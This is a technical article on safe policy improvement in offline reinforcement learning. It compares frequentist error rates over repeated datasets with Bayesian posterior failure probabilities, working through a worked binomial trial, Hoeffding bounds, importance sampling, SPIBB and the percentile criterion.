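# Confidence in safe policy improvement: error rates over repeated datasets versus belief given one dataset

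## Safe policy improvement and the two meanings of its failure probability

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Using only a log of an organisation's past decisions and their outcomes, an algorithm must compute a new decision rule, or policy, and guarantee that it does no worse than the current one. A finite log may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee carries a failure probability δ, often set to 0.05. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) describe settings where a bad update does lasting harm, such as software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, or crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear.

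The failure probability δ refers to the event that the new rule turns out worse than the old one. That probability can describe variation in the log, which depended partly on chance and could have come out differently, or uncertainty about the world, which the log doesn't fully determine. Some guarantees in this field concern the first and some the second, and researchers often write both with the same symbols.

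### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of the world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) defines it by a set of states, one of them initial; a set of actions; a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a bounded reward R(s, a); and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a patient on a long course of medication, the state could be the patient's condition this week, the action a dose, and the reward a health score.

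A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If it runs in an environment M, it produces a random sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the average, over all such sequences, of the discounted total reward. With r₀ for the first reward, r₁ for the second and so on:

$$\rho(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \pi, M\,\big]$$

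The return is therefore a fixed number for each pair of policy and environment. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead uses "return" for the reward of a single run and calls its expected value "performance".

The dataset D is a log of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. The baseline policy π_b is the policy now in use. It often produced the log too, but it need not have; Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, assume only that every recorded next state came from the true transition probabilities T. These probabilities are unknown. Rewards are easier to handle, and many authors treat them as known, so "unknown environment" mostly means "unknown T". The environment must also stay the same between logging and deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become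 approximate where it drifts, and mention that firms commonly retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason.

### The problem and its failure event

In recent papers the requirement on the new policy π_I, in the true environment M*, looks like this:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_I, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If ζ is above zero, the new policy can perform slightly worse than the baseline and still count as safe. Galesloot and colleagues use this inequality, and Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) use a strict version of it in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*.

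An algorithm can meet the requirement trivially by always returning the baseline. Real algorithms also return the baseline, or propose nothing, when they have too little data, and this counts as a success. The guarantee limits harm but does not determine how often the algorithm returns an improvement. For this reason, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) measures both a mistake rate (the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline) and an improvement rate (the probability of returning one strictly better) in its experiments.

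Neither group of authors attaches a subscript to "Pr" in the inequality to show what it ranges over. Write A for the algorithm, so that A(D) is the policy it computes from dataset D, and set ζ to zero for simplicity. The failure event F is then "the policy computed from dataset D has a lower return than the baseline in environment M":

$$F = \{(M, D) : \rho(A(D), M) < \rho(\pi_b, M)\}$$

F depends on both the dataset and the environment. In a fixed environment, a different dataset can turn a success into a failure because the algorithm computes a different policy. A different environment can also do this when the dataset is fixed, because the same policy earns a different return.

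### A trial with twenty episodes

A much smaller problem has the same structure. A candidate policy succeeds in each episode (one complete run) with an unknown probability θ, independently of the other episodes. The baseline's owner knows that it succeeds half the time. The owner runs the candidate for 20 trial episodes, counts k successes, and decides whether to deploy the candidate or keep the baseline. With δ = 0.05, which values of k justify deployment?

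If a success earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the candidate's return is θ and the baseline's is 0.5. We can then describe the environment by θ alone and the dataset by k alone. The algorithm decides whether to deploy the candidate, and a sensible one deploys it when k ≥ c for some threshold c. Deploying is a failure if θ < 0.5, and keeping the baseline is never a failure. So F occurs exactly when θ < 0.5, which depends on the environment, and k ≥ c, which depends on the data.

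The owner in this trial watches the candidate itself, whereas most logs come from the baseline and an algorithm has to infer from them how another policy would have done. The trial also has only one candidate, so it leaves out the search among many policies. Leaving out both difficulties isolates the question of what δ means.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior and two kinds of interval

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data in a given environment. In the trial it is the binomial formula:

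$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{20}{k}\,\theta^k (1-\theta)^{20-k}$$

Fourteen successes have probability 0.19 if θ is 0.7 and 0.04 if θ is 0.5, so the data favour 0.7 over 0.5 by about five to one. That ratio does not yet give a probability that θ is 0.7, or that it is above 0.5. The formula adds up to 1 over the possible values of k when θ is fixed, but the area under it from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is only 1/21 when k is fixed.

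Assigning a probability to θ requires a prior, which is a distribution over environments that expresses what was plausible before the data came in. The prior may rest on how earlier candidates performed, on expert knowledge, or on a convention such as giving all values of θ equal weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over environments given the one dataset observed.

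The same method works for an MDP, with a separate distribution over the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair. Petrik and Russell give an example with three possible next states that appear 3, 2 and 5 times in the data. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, with parameters (1, 1, 1). Adding the counts gives a posterior with parameters (4, 3, 6) and mean probabilities of about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. The raw frequencies are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the prior moves the estimates slightly towards equal probabilities.

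Statisticians use these ingredients to build two kinds of interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value for at least 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is, so the 95% is a property of the procedure. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, given the dataset at hand and the prior. Safe policy improvement needs only a lower bound on the candidate's return, which either kind of interval can supply. The candidate passes if this bound exceeds the baseline's return.

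### Two conditional probabilities of failure

We can picture a table with a row for every environment, a column for every dataset, and a cross in each cell where F occurs. We can read it along a row or down a column.

Along a row, the environment M stays fixed and the datasets vary as the likelihood dictates:

$$P(F \mid M) = \sum_{D \,:\, \rho(A(D),M) < \rho(\pi_b,M)} P(D \mid M)$$

P(F | M) is the fraction of datasets from M that would lead the algorithm to a policy worse than the baseline. Since nobody knows which M is the real one, a coverage guarantee requires P(F | M) to be at most δ for every M the model allows. The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, but it must hold even for an M that everyone would consider far-fetched.

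Down a column, the dataset D stays fixed, and with it the policy A(D). Environments now vary as the posterior dictates:

$$P(F \mid D) = \int_{M \,:\, \rho(A(D),M) < \rho(\pi_b,M)} p(M \mid D)\, dM$$

This is the share of posterior probability on environments where this particular policy is worse than the baseline. A posterior guarantee requires this share to be at most δ for the dataset in hand. Both formulas use the same crosses with different weights, but neither number determines the other. Similarly, a medical test's false-positive rate alone does not determine how likely it is that a patient with a positive result is healthy.

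Petrik and Russell draw this distinction for the very problem of learning a policy from a fixed dataset. In their Remark 2.1 they explain that under Bayesian assumptions the true transition probabilities P* are the random variable, and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset. In the frequentist approach, which treats probability as a long-run frequency, the dataset is the random variable and the guarantee is conditional on P*. They then prove one theorem of each sort. Both concern a robust value function, meaning the value a policy would have if the worst transition probabilities in some plausible set were the true ones. If the set contains the truth, this worst case is a lower bound on the policy's real value. When they build the set from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far sample averages stray from their expected values, they get

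$$\mathbb{P}_{D}\left[\hat v^{\pi} \le v^{\pi}_{P^*}\ \ \forall \pi \,\middle|\, P^*\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

and when they build it from the posterior they get

$$\mathbb{P}_{P^*}\left[\hat v^{\pi} \le v^{\pi}_{P^*}\ \ \forall \pi \,\middle|\, D\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inequality inside the brackets has not changed. Only the subscript and the condition have traded places.

Their bad event is a lower bound that lies above the true value, which is not quite the same as F. Suppose the baseline's return is known and the owner deploys a policy only if its lower bound reaches that return. If the deployed policy is in fact worse than the baseline, its lower bound must have been too high. Every occurrence of F is therefore also a failure of the bound, so δ limits the probability of both.

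Even this paper uses the word "safe" inconsistently in one place. Its formal definition of a "safe" return estimate is conditional on the dataset, but it also applies the word to the Hoeffding result, where the probability is over datasets. Readers have to use the remark to supply the other condition there.

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) are more explicit in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. They first state their objective, the percentile criterion (a return threshold that the policy must reach with high probability), with the probability taken over the posterior. For the frequentist version, they write the policy as a function of the dataset and take the probability over datasets drawn from the true model P*. Here P* is fixed but unknown, so the analyst reasons about one possible environment at a time without knowing which is real. They correctly call P* "fixed",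 but a few lines earlier they write that the frequentist view "assumes that the true model P* is known", which cannot be meant literally, since there would then be nothing to learn.

Thomas and colleagues use both readings in the same section, with less warning that they differ. They call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the required performance is at most δ. This is a property of the algorithm, and the lower bounds it relies on have an error rate defined over repeated datasets. They also call a single policy safe if one can ensure with confidence 1 − δ that it performs well enough, and describe this as "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data". Read strictly, this description refers to a posterior probability, which their method cannot compute because it has no prior.

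SPIBB, the algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, has been explained using both meanings of the failure probability. It copies the baseline wherever the log contains too few examples of a state and action, and optimises elsewhere. Laroche and colleagues start from a constraint on the posterior over MDPs and describe their bounds as Bayesian, in contrast to the frequentist bounds of methods like that of Thomas and colleagues. Galesloot and colleagues explain the same algorithm through a set of MDPs that captures the true MDP with the required probability. The size of this set typically comes from concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, which describe how samples vary around a fixed truth, so this is a coverage argument. The experiments of Laroche and colleagues also test how the algorithm behaves over repeated datasets. They kept a gridworld, a small maze, fixed, generated a new dataset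 100,000 times, trained a policy on each and looked at how the worst policies did. These experiments don't measure the posterior probability in their constraint.

This looseness is sometimes harmless. Confidence and credible intervals coincide for the mean of a normal distribution with known variance and a flat prior, so an analyst who confuses them still reports the right numbers. In general, though, the two intervals can differ.

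In the trial, the coverage guarantee limits how often k would reach the threshold c if the owner repeated the 20-episode trial many times with the same candidate. For every θ below 0.5, the probability of reaching c must be at most 0.05, and the owner can choose c to ensure this before the first episode. The posterior guarantee applies to the candidate after its trial is over. Suppose k was 14. Given a prior for θ, the owner calculates the posterior probability that θ is below 0.5 and may deploy the candidate if that probability is at most 0.05. This calculation depends on the prior and the observed k, but not on other counts that might have occurred.

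Neither probability covers luck in a single episode after deployment. A candidate with θ = 0.7 still fails in three episodes out of ten, but these failures are not instances of F, because F compares returns, which are already averages over episodes. Deploying a candidate with θ = 0.4 is a failure even if its first episode succeeds. Laroche and colleagues distinguish parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the environment, from internal uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains in a known environment. The objective in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) handles the two separately. It takes an expectation over random runs, then applies a risk measure, such as a low quantile, to that expectation over the unknown transition probabilities. More data reduce the doubt about the transition probabilities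 but not the randomness within a run. An owner for whom one bad episode would be a disaster therefore needs a different objective, such as the one in *RASR* (2022), which accounts for both kinds of uncertainty.

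## The case for counting errors over repeated datasets

A coverage guarantee applies in every environment that meets its assumptions, and so in the real one, whichever that is. A hospital, the company that sells it dosing software and the regulator that approves the software may disagree about which environments are likely, but they can all use a coverage guarantee at δ = 0.05 without giving up their views or writing down a prior.

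The limit on failures also survives averaging. Suppose the company runs its algorithm in many hospitals, whose environments follow some distribution p(M) that nobody knows. For every possible p(M), the overall failure probability satisfies

$$P(F) = \int P(F \mid M)\,p(M)\,dM \;\le\; \int \delta\,p(M)\,dM = \delta$$

On average, at most one hospital in twenty ends up with a worse policy, even if the company is quite wrong about what a typical hospital looks like.

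Methods that don't use a prior still need assumptions. They typically assume that the environment is an MDP that doesn't change and that the recorded runs are independent. Some also assume that the log includes the probability with which the old policy chose each action. These assumptions concern how the log was produced, not which environments are plausible, and an organisation can check some of them. For example, it can look up the probabilities if its own software chose the actions.

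### Two thresholds for the trial

In the 20-episode trial, a coverage guarantee depends on choosing the threshold c before the first episode. Candidates with a higher success rate θ are more likely to reach any given c, so among those worse than the baseline, the ones just below θ = 0.5 are the most likely to be accepted. If at most 5% of datasets reach c when θ is exactly 0.5, the guarantee holds for every lower θ.

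Hoeffding's inequality gives one such threshold. For n independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a lower confidence bound on θ:

$$\frac{k}{20} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \cdot 20}} = \frac{k}{20} - 0.274$$

The owner deploys the candidate if this bound is at least 0.5, which requires 16 successes.

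An exact binomial test requires only 15 successes. It adds up the binomial probabilities at θ = 0.5 and sets c to the smallest number of successes that at most 5% of datasets reach. A candidate with θ = 0.5 achieves 14 or more successes in 5.8% of datasets, slightly too often, and 15 or more in 2.1%.

| True success rate θ | Datasets that lead to deployment, Hoeffding (k ≥ 16) | Datasets that lead to deployment, exact test (k ≥ 15) |
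|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 5.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | 23.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.8 | 63.0% | 80.4% |

Deployment is a failure only when θ is below 0.5, so the failure rate never exceeds 0.6% with Hoeffding's bound or 2.1% with the exact test. Both are below the 5% the owner was willing to accept, though the exact test's rate is below 5% only because successes come in whole numbers. Hoeffding's bound is more cautious because it holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, while the exact test uses the fact that every episode either succeeds or fails. As a result, Hoeffding's bound rejects good candidates more often. A candidate that succeeds 70% of the time passes the exact test in 42% of trials and Hoeffding's bound in only 24%. A candidate with fourteen successes passes neither test.

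### Scoring a new policy on an old policy's log

The owner of the trial could run the candidate. Thomas and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee for a policy that nobody has run, using only trajectories (complete runs of bounded length) from earlier policies. They rescale the total reward of a trajectory τ to a number R(τ) between 0 and 1 and multiply it by an importance weight, which compares how likely the new policy π and the old policy π_b were to take the recorded actions:

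$$\hat\rho(\pi \mid \tau, \pi_b) = R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose a patient received two doses. The old policy chose them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the new policy would choose them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. The weight is (0.5/0.5) × (0.6/0.2) = 3. This trajectory counts three times because the new policy would produce it three times as often.

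The method needs no model of the environment because the probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The expected value of the weighted return is therefore exactly the new policy's expected return, unless the new policy takes actions that the old one never tried. In that case, the log contains none of the resulting trajectories and the estimate is too low on average, which is the safer error for a safety test.

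The trouble is variance. An action that the old policy takes with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.9 contributes a factor of 9, and ten of these in a row give a weight of about 3.5 billion. Trajectories like this hardly ever appear in a log, and a single one would swamp the average. Thomas and colleagues therefore cut off every weighted return at a level c. With Y̅ for the average of the n truncated values and s for their standard deviation, the lower confidence bound is

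$$\bar Y \;-\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Truncation can only lower the expected value, so a valid lower bound for the truncated returns is also valid for the original returns. A small c discards much of the new policy's apparent advantage, while a large c increases the last term. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, that term is about 0.0086c, so a cut-off at 10 lowers the bound by almost 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

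The user also sets a minimum performance ρ₋. The algorithm selects one candidate policy, using data separate from the test data, and computes the lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

A candidate whose true performance is below ρ₋ can pass only if its lower bound exceeds that performance. The bound is constructed so that this happens on at most a fraction δ of datasets.

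This argument holds wherever the candidate came from. Thomas and colleagues prefer a search that predicts which policies will pass the test, but they note that any algorithm for learning from logged data could propose the candidate. This is a good answer to the complaint that methods without a prior waste expert knowledge, because experts can put everything they believe into the search. If they are wrong, the candidate will probably fail the test and the organisation will miss a possible improvement, but the safety guarantee will still hold.

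The guarantee is relative to the number ρ₋, though, not to the baseline itself. In the experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If such an estimate is too low, a policy can exceed it and still be worse than the baseline, and δ does not account for this error.

### How often the bounds fail

Besides the concentration bound, the paper uses two others. One is Student's t-test, which treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The other is a bootstrap method called BCa, which approximates the distribution of the average by resampling the data. Both give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ for some distributions. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either one "semi-safe", meaning that it would be safe if a reasonable but false assumption were true.

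One experiment compared the concentration bound, the t-test and the BCa bootstrap on samples from a gamma distribution (shape 2, scale 50), which has a long upper tail similar to that of importance-weighted returns. Each method computed a 95% lower bound on the mean from between 20 and 2,000 observations, and a bound above the true mean counted as an error. The concentration bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate started well below the permitted 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed near 5% at every sample size.

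Zero errors in 100,000 trials puts the true error rate for this distribution below about 0.003% (with 95% confidence), less than a thousandth of the rate the user asked for. This caution can make it hard to accept even a good candidate. In the 20-episode trial with c = 1, the same bound exceeds 0.5 only if the candidate succeeds in all 20 episodes, which a candidate with θ = 0.5 does about once in a million trials.

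On these results, BCa is the better tool for gamma-distributed data. But a guarantee for every environment has to cover distributions that nobody has simulated, and only the concentration bound is proven to do so. The experiment also tests only a lower bound on a mean and involves no policies, so it cannot show how often the full algorithm would return a bad policy.

The paper has three other experiments: a small gridworld, a digital marketing problem built on a company's real data, and Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. At δ = 0.05, the rate at which the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe was zero in the first two and below 0.6% in Mountain Car, whichever bound it used. These figures are encouraging, but their theoretical basis is weaker than it seems. They come from DAEDALUS2, a version of the algorithm that improves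 the policy repeatedly and keeps reusing old test data, and the proof covers this version only until its first change of policy. The marketing curves average only ten trials, so if the error rates come from the same runs, the zero there is not strong evidence.

Repeated improvement weakens the guarantee even when each round uses new data. The limit δ applies to each round separately, so the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds can be as high as kδ. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

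### Putting a ball around the model

Importance weights avoid estimating the transition probabilities. The other main route estimates them and allows for the error. For each state s and action a, let p̄ be the observed frequencies of the next states, n the number of times the pair appears in the log, and S and A the numbers of states and actions. Petrik and Russell describe the standard ambiguity set, a ball of probability distributions around p̄:

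$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \left\{p : \|p - \bar p\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}}\,\right\}$$

The distance ‖p − p̄‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. It can be at most 2.

The proof that these balls contain the truth for at least 1 − δ of datasets uses Hoeffding's inequality and adds up the resulting bounds. If p̄ is further than the radius ψ from the true probabilities p*, then some group of next states has an observed frequency that exceeds its true probability by more than ψ/2. For any one group, the observed frequency is an average of n zeros and ones, like the success rate in the trial, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an excess to exp(−nψ²/2). There are fewer than 2^S groups, so the probability that any of them has such an excess is at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2), which equals δ/(SA) with the radius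 above. There are SA pairs of state and action, so the probability that any ball misses the truth is at most δ.

The proof never uses the actual values of p*, so the result holds in every environment with these states and actions.

When the balls contain the true transition probabilities, the policy's worst-case return over the environments they allow is a lower bound on its true return. This bound is practical to compute because the worst transition probabilities can be found separately for each state and action. Choosing them separately also lowers the bound, since it allows the worst case to occur in every state and action at once.

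Whenever the truth lies inside the balls, the lower bound holds for every policy at once. An algorithm can therefore compare any number of policies on the same data without increasing δ. Thomas and colleagues' test of a single candidate does not allow this.

The balls are large when there is little data. In Petrik and Russell's example of ten observations, with frequencies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the radius at δ = 0.05 is 1.11. The ball then includes the probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which rule out the third state even though it accounts for half of the observations. The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution for nearly all datasets from any environment, and it doesn't depend on how badly a particular distribution fits the dataset in hand.

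Simulations show that the Hoeffding bound is conservative, as in the gamma test. Petrik and Russell simulated a single transition from one state to five others, with 200 datasets of each size. The bound never exceeded the true value, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A new policy's worst-case return is often too pessimistic to beat the baseline's actual return. It makes more sense to compare both policies in the same environment and look for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline, because uncertainty about parts of the environment where the two behave alike then matters less. But this optimisation is NP-hard, so no efficient way to solve it is known. Laroche and colleagues propose SPIBB to avoid this difficulty.

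SPIBB first counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. If a pair appears fewer times than a threshold N∧, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm then estimates an MDP from the observed frequencies and finds the policy with the highest return in that MDP, subject to this constraint.

The paper illustrates a single improvement step in a state with four actions:

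| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough visits? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

An ordinary algorithm would always choose a₄, which has the highest estimated value. That estimate rests on too few visits, so SPIBB leaves the probability of a₄ at 0.2. It also leaves a₁ at 0.1, although a₁ looks like the worst of the four. The remaining 0.7 goes to a₃, the better of the two actions with enough data.

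Copying bad actions like a₁ is a drawback. Rarely tried actions are often rare because the baseline's designers thought poorly of them, or because the baseline was merely exploring. One variant drops such actions, which would give a₃ a probability of 1 in the example. Another lets their probability fall but not rise, which would give a₃ a probability of 0.8. Laroche and colleagues introduce these variants without a guarantee.

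For the basic algorithm, they do have one. Let V_max be the largest absolute value a return can have, and choose N∧ so that the Hoeffding ball of every pair with enough visits has a radius of at most ε. In the early version of the paper, the new policy then satisfies

$$\rho(\pi, M^*) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \frac{4\,\varepsilon\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability ranges over datasets, and no prior enters the proof.

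The allowance on the right-hand side of the bound is 80εV_max at γ = 0.95, but no policy can be more than 2V_max below another. The bound therefore excludes nothing until ε is below 0.025, which takes a very large number of visits. Experimenters tend to set N∧ by hand at a much lower value. Copying the baseline is still sensible there, but the theorem no longer explains why it works.

### Guarantees of this kind in recent work

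Galesloot and colleagues build on these proofs. They use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each transition probability, instead of a ball around each list of them, and divide the total failure probability δ among the transitions. The intervals contain the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the user already knows which transitions are possible.

They use this set for a second kind of safety. The user marks some states as unsafe and others as targets. For each action, the algorithm computes the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and blocks the action if this probability is too high. SPIBB then improves on a version of the baseline that avoids the blocked actions. Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, blocking generally raised both the average return and the average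 of the ten worst runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the ten worst runs with blocking were better than the average run without it at every dataset size.

The phrase "conditioned on a dataset" in their main theorem doesn't fit the proof. Fixing the dataset also fixes the intervals, which leaves no randomness for Hoeffding's inequality to apply to.

Large neural networks are a harder case, because no log contains every state of a video game often enough. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, study policies that improve while interacting with the environment. Their method keeps the new policy's action probabilities within a fixed ratio of the old ones. They prove that the true improvement is at least the improvement in a learned model minus an error term, which depends on how well the model predicts rewards and transitions on the old policy's data. This result contains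 no δ. A later theorem does, but its δ is a probability over the states that the old policy visits, which is neither of the two meanings at issue here. An appendix gives a version for fixed datasets with conventional confidence bounds.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply the logic of repeated sampling to the harm a policy can do to individuals even when it raises the average outcome. For example, if a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, treating everyone improves the average. Their method uses data from a randomised experiment to limit the probability that the policy treats a new individual who would have done better without treatment. This probability, taken over both the experimental data and the new individual, stays at or below a chosen level α for any sample size and any distribution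 of outcomes, as long as the new individual comes from the same population as the participants.

Nobody can observe the harm directly, because each participant either receives the treatment or does not. The method instead uses an observable proxy, compares the new individual with participants from the experiment, and computes a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would be harmful. It recommends treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

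This is related to safe policy improvement but isn't an instance of it. Treating people at random with probability α would also satisfy the constraint, as the paper points out. If the treatment harmed everyone, that policy would stay within the limit on individual harm but lower the average outcome, which counts as a failure in safe policy improvement.

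## The case for a probability given the dataset in hand

In the 20-episode trial, a candidate with 14 successes fails both the exact test and Hoeffding's bound. Both thresholds depend on how often a candidate with θ = 0.5 would score at least as well in other trials. But the owner has to decide about this candidate from this trial alone, and the other results it might have had, such as 9 or 17 successes, will make no difference after deployment. On this view, the relevant risk is the probability that this policy is worse than the baseline, given this dataset.

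The other half of the argument is that knowledge from outside the dataset should count. Suppose earlier candidates from the same team succeeded about 70% of the time. With a coverage guarantee, the owner can use this fact to choose which candidate to test, but the exact test still requires 15 successes regardless. A posterior guarantee lets the owner include the history in the decision itself, through the prior.

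### The trial with a prior

Give θ a uniform prior, so that all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start. After k successes in 20 episodes, the posterior is a Beta distribution (the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet) with parameters k + 1 and 21 − k. The area under it below 0.5 is the posterior probability that the candidate is worse than the baseline:

| Successes k | Posterior probability that θ < 0.5 |
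|---|---|
| 12 | 19.2% |
| 13 | 9.5% |
| 14 | 3.9% |
| 15 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 0.4% |

At δ = 0.05, the owner needs 14 successes to deploy, one fewer than the exact test requires. This threshold depends on the prior. It falls to 13 with a Beta(7, 3) prior, which has a mean of 0.7 and suits the team with the good record, and rises to 17 with a Beta(3, 7) prior, which has a mean of 0.3.

The posterior also doesn't depend on the owner's plan for ending the trial. Suppose the owner had planned to stop at the sixth failure instead of after 20 episodes, and that failure happened to come in episode 20. The record would still be 14 successes and 6 failures. A candidate with θ = 0.5 scores at least 14 successes in 5.8% of 20-episode trials, but it reaches 14 successes before its sixth failure in 3.2% of trials that stop there. The same record therefore fails an exact 5% test if the owner planned 20 episodes,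 but passes if the owner planned to stop at the sixth failure. The posterior failure probability is 3.9% under both plans because the likelihood is proportional to θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶ in each case.

Those who prefer coverage are right that the plan affects how many bad candidates get through, so an error rate has to reflect it. This matters to a regulator who approves plans in advance. The owner with a finished trial has a different question, and it is hard to see why an intention that changed nothing in the record should affect the answer.

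### What follows if the prior is right

The posterior guarantee concerns one dataset at a time, but it also limits failures over many uses if the environments really follow the prior. Write 1(deploy) for a quantity that is 1 when the algorithm deploys a new policy and 0 when it keeps the baseline. The dataset settles which of the two happens. Given D, the probability of deploying a bad policy is therefore P(F | D) if the algorithm deploys and 0 otherwise. Averaging over datasets gives

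$$P(F \text{ and deploy}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{deploy})\, P(F \mid D)\big] \;\le\; \delta \, P(\text{deploy})$$

The inequality holds because the algorithm deploys a policy only when P(F | D) is at most δ. Dividing both sides by P(deploy) shows that at most a fraction δ of the *deployed* policies are worse than their baselines.

A coverage guarantee limits failures only as a share of all uses, including those where the algorithm kept the baseline. If only one hospital in twenty receives a new policy, a guarantee at δ = 0.05 can hold even if every new policy is worse than the old one. The hospitals that changed their policy would probably prefer the Bayesian limit, if they could rely on it.

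In the trial with a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely before the data come in, so the owner deploys a third of all candidates. Only 0.8% of the deployed candidates are worse than the baseline. This is far below the 5% limit because the posterior failure probability is close to 5% only at k = 14. The lower threshold also lets through more of the candidates that are better than the baseline. Of these, 66% reach 14 successes, 57% reach the 15 required by the exact test and 48% reach the 16 required by Hoeffding's bound.

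These figures hold only for a population of candidates whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. But the derivation makes no assumption about when data collection stops, so an owner who checks the posterior after each episode and stops as soon as it permits deployment still gets the same limit, provided the prior is right.

### The percentile criterion

With a single candidate, the owner only has to calculate one posterior probability. An MDP has a vast number of possible policies, and each has its own posterior distribution of returns. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed choosing among them by a percentile of that distribution, as a compromise between optimism and pessimism about the unknown parameters. In the notation used here, the version that the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016)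 gives is

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_{M \mid D}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The criterion scores each policy by the highest return y that it reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and selects the policy with the highest y. At δ = 0.5 this is the policy with the best median return, and at δ = 0 it is the one with the best worst-case return. If the selected policy's y is at least as high as the baseline's known return, then P(F | D) is at most δ and the policy satisfies the posterior guarantee. Otherwise the organisation can keep the baseline or collect more data.

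The posterior usually comes from a separate Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, combines these priors with normal priors for unknown rewards, which, like the Dirichlet, keep their form after an update. The Dirichlet is still the standard choice. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows general priors but uses the Dirichlet to analyze how much computation is needed. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a parameter of 1 for every possible next state as a common default when there is no prior knowledge. With 50 possible next states, this default carries as much weight as 50 observations, so it outweighs ten real observations five to one.

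Mannor used data from a women's clothing retailer to show that parameter uncertainty is large enough to matter. He built a 64-state model from the purchase histories of 1.7 million customers and re-estimated it on 250 sub-samples of 657,000 observations each. The estimated value per customer, roughly $24 to $31, had a standard deviation of $2 across the sub-samples. This standard deviation measures variation over datasets rather than the spread of a posterior, but it shows how far off an estimate from even a single large log can be.

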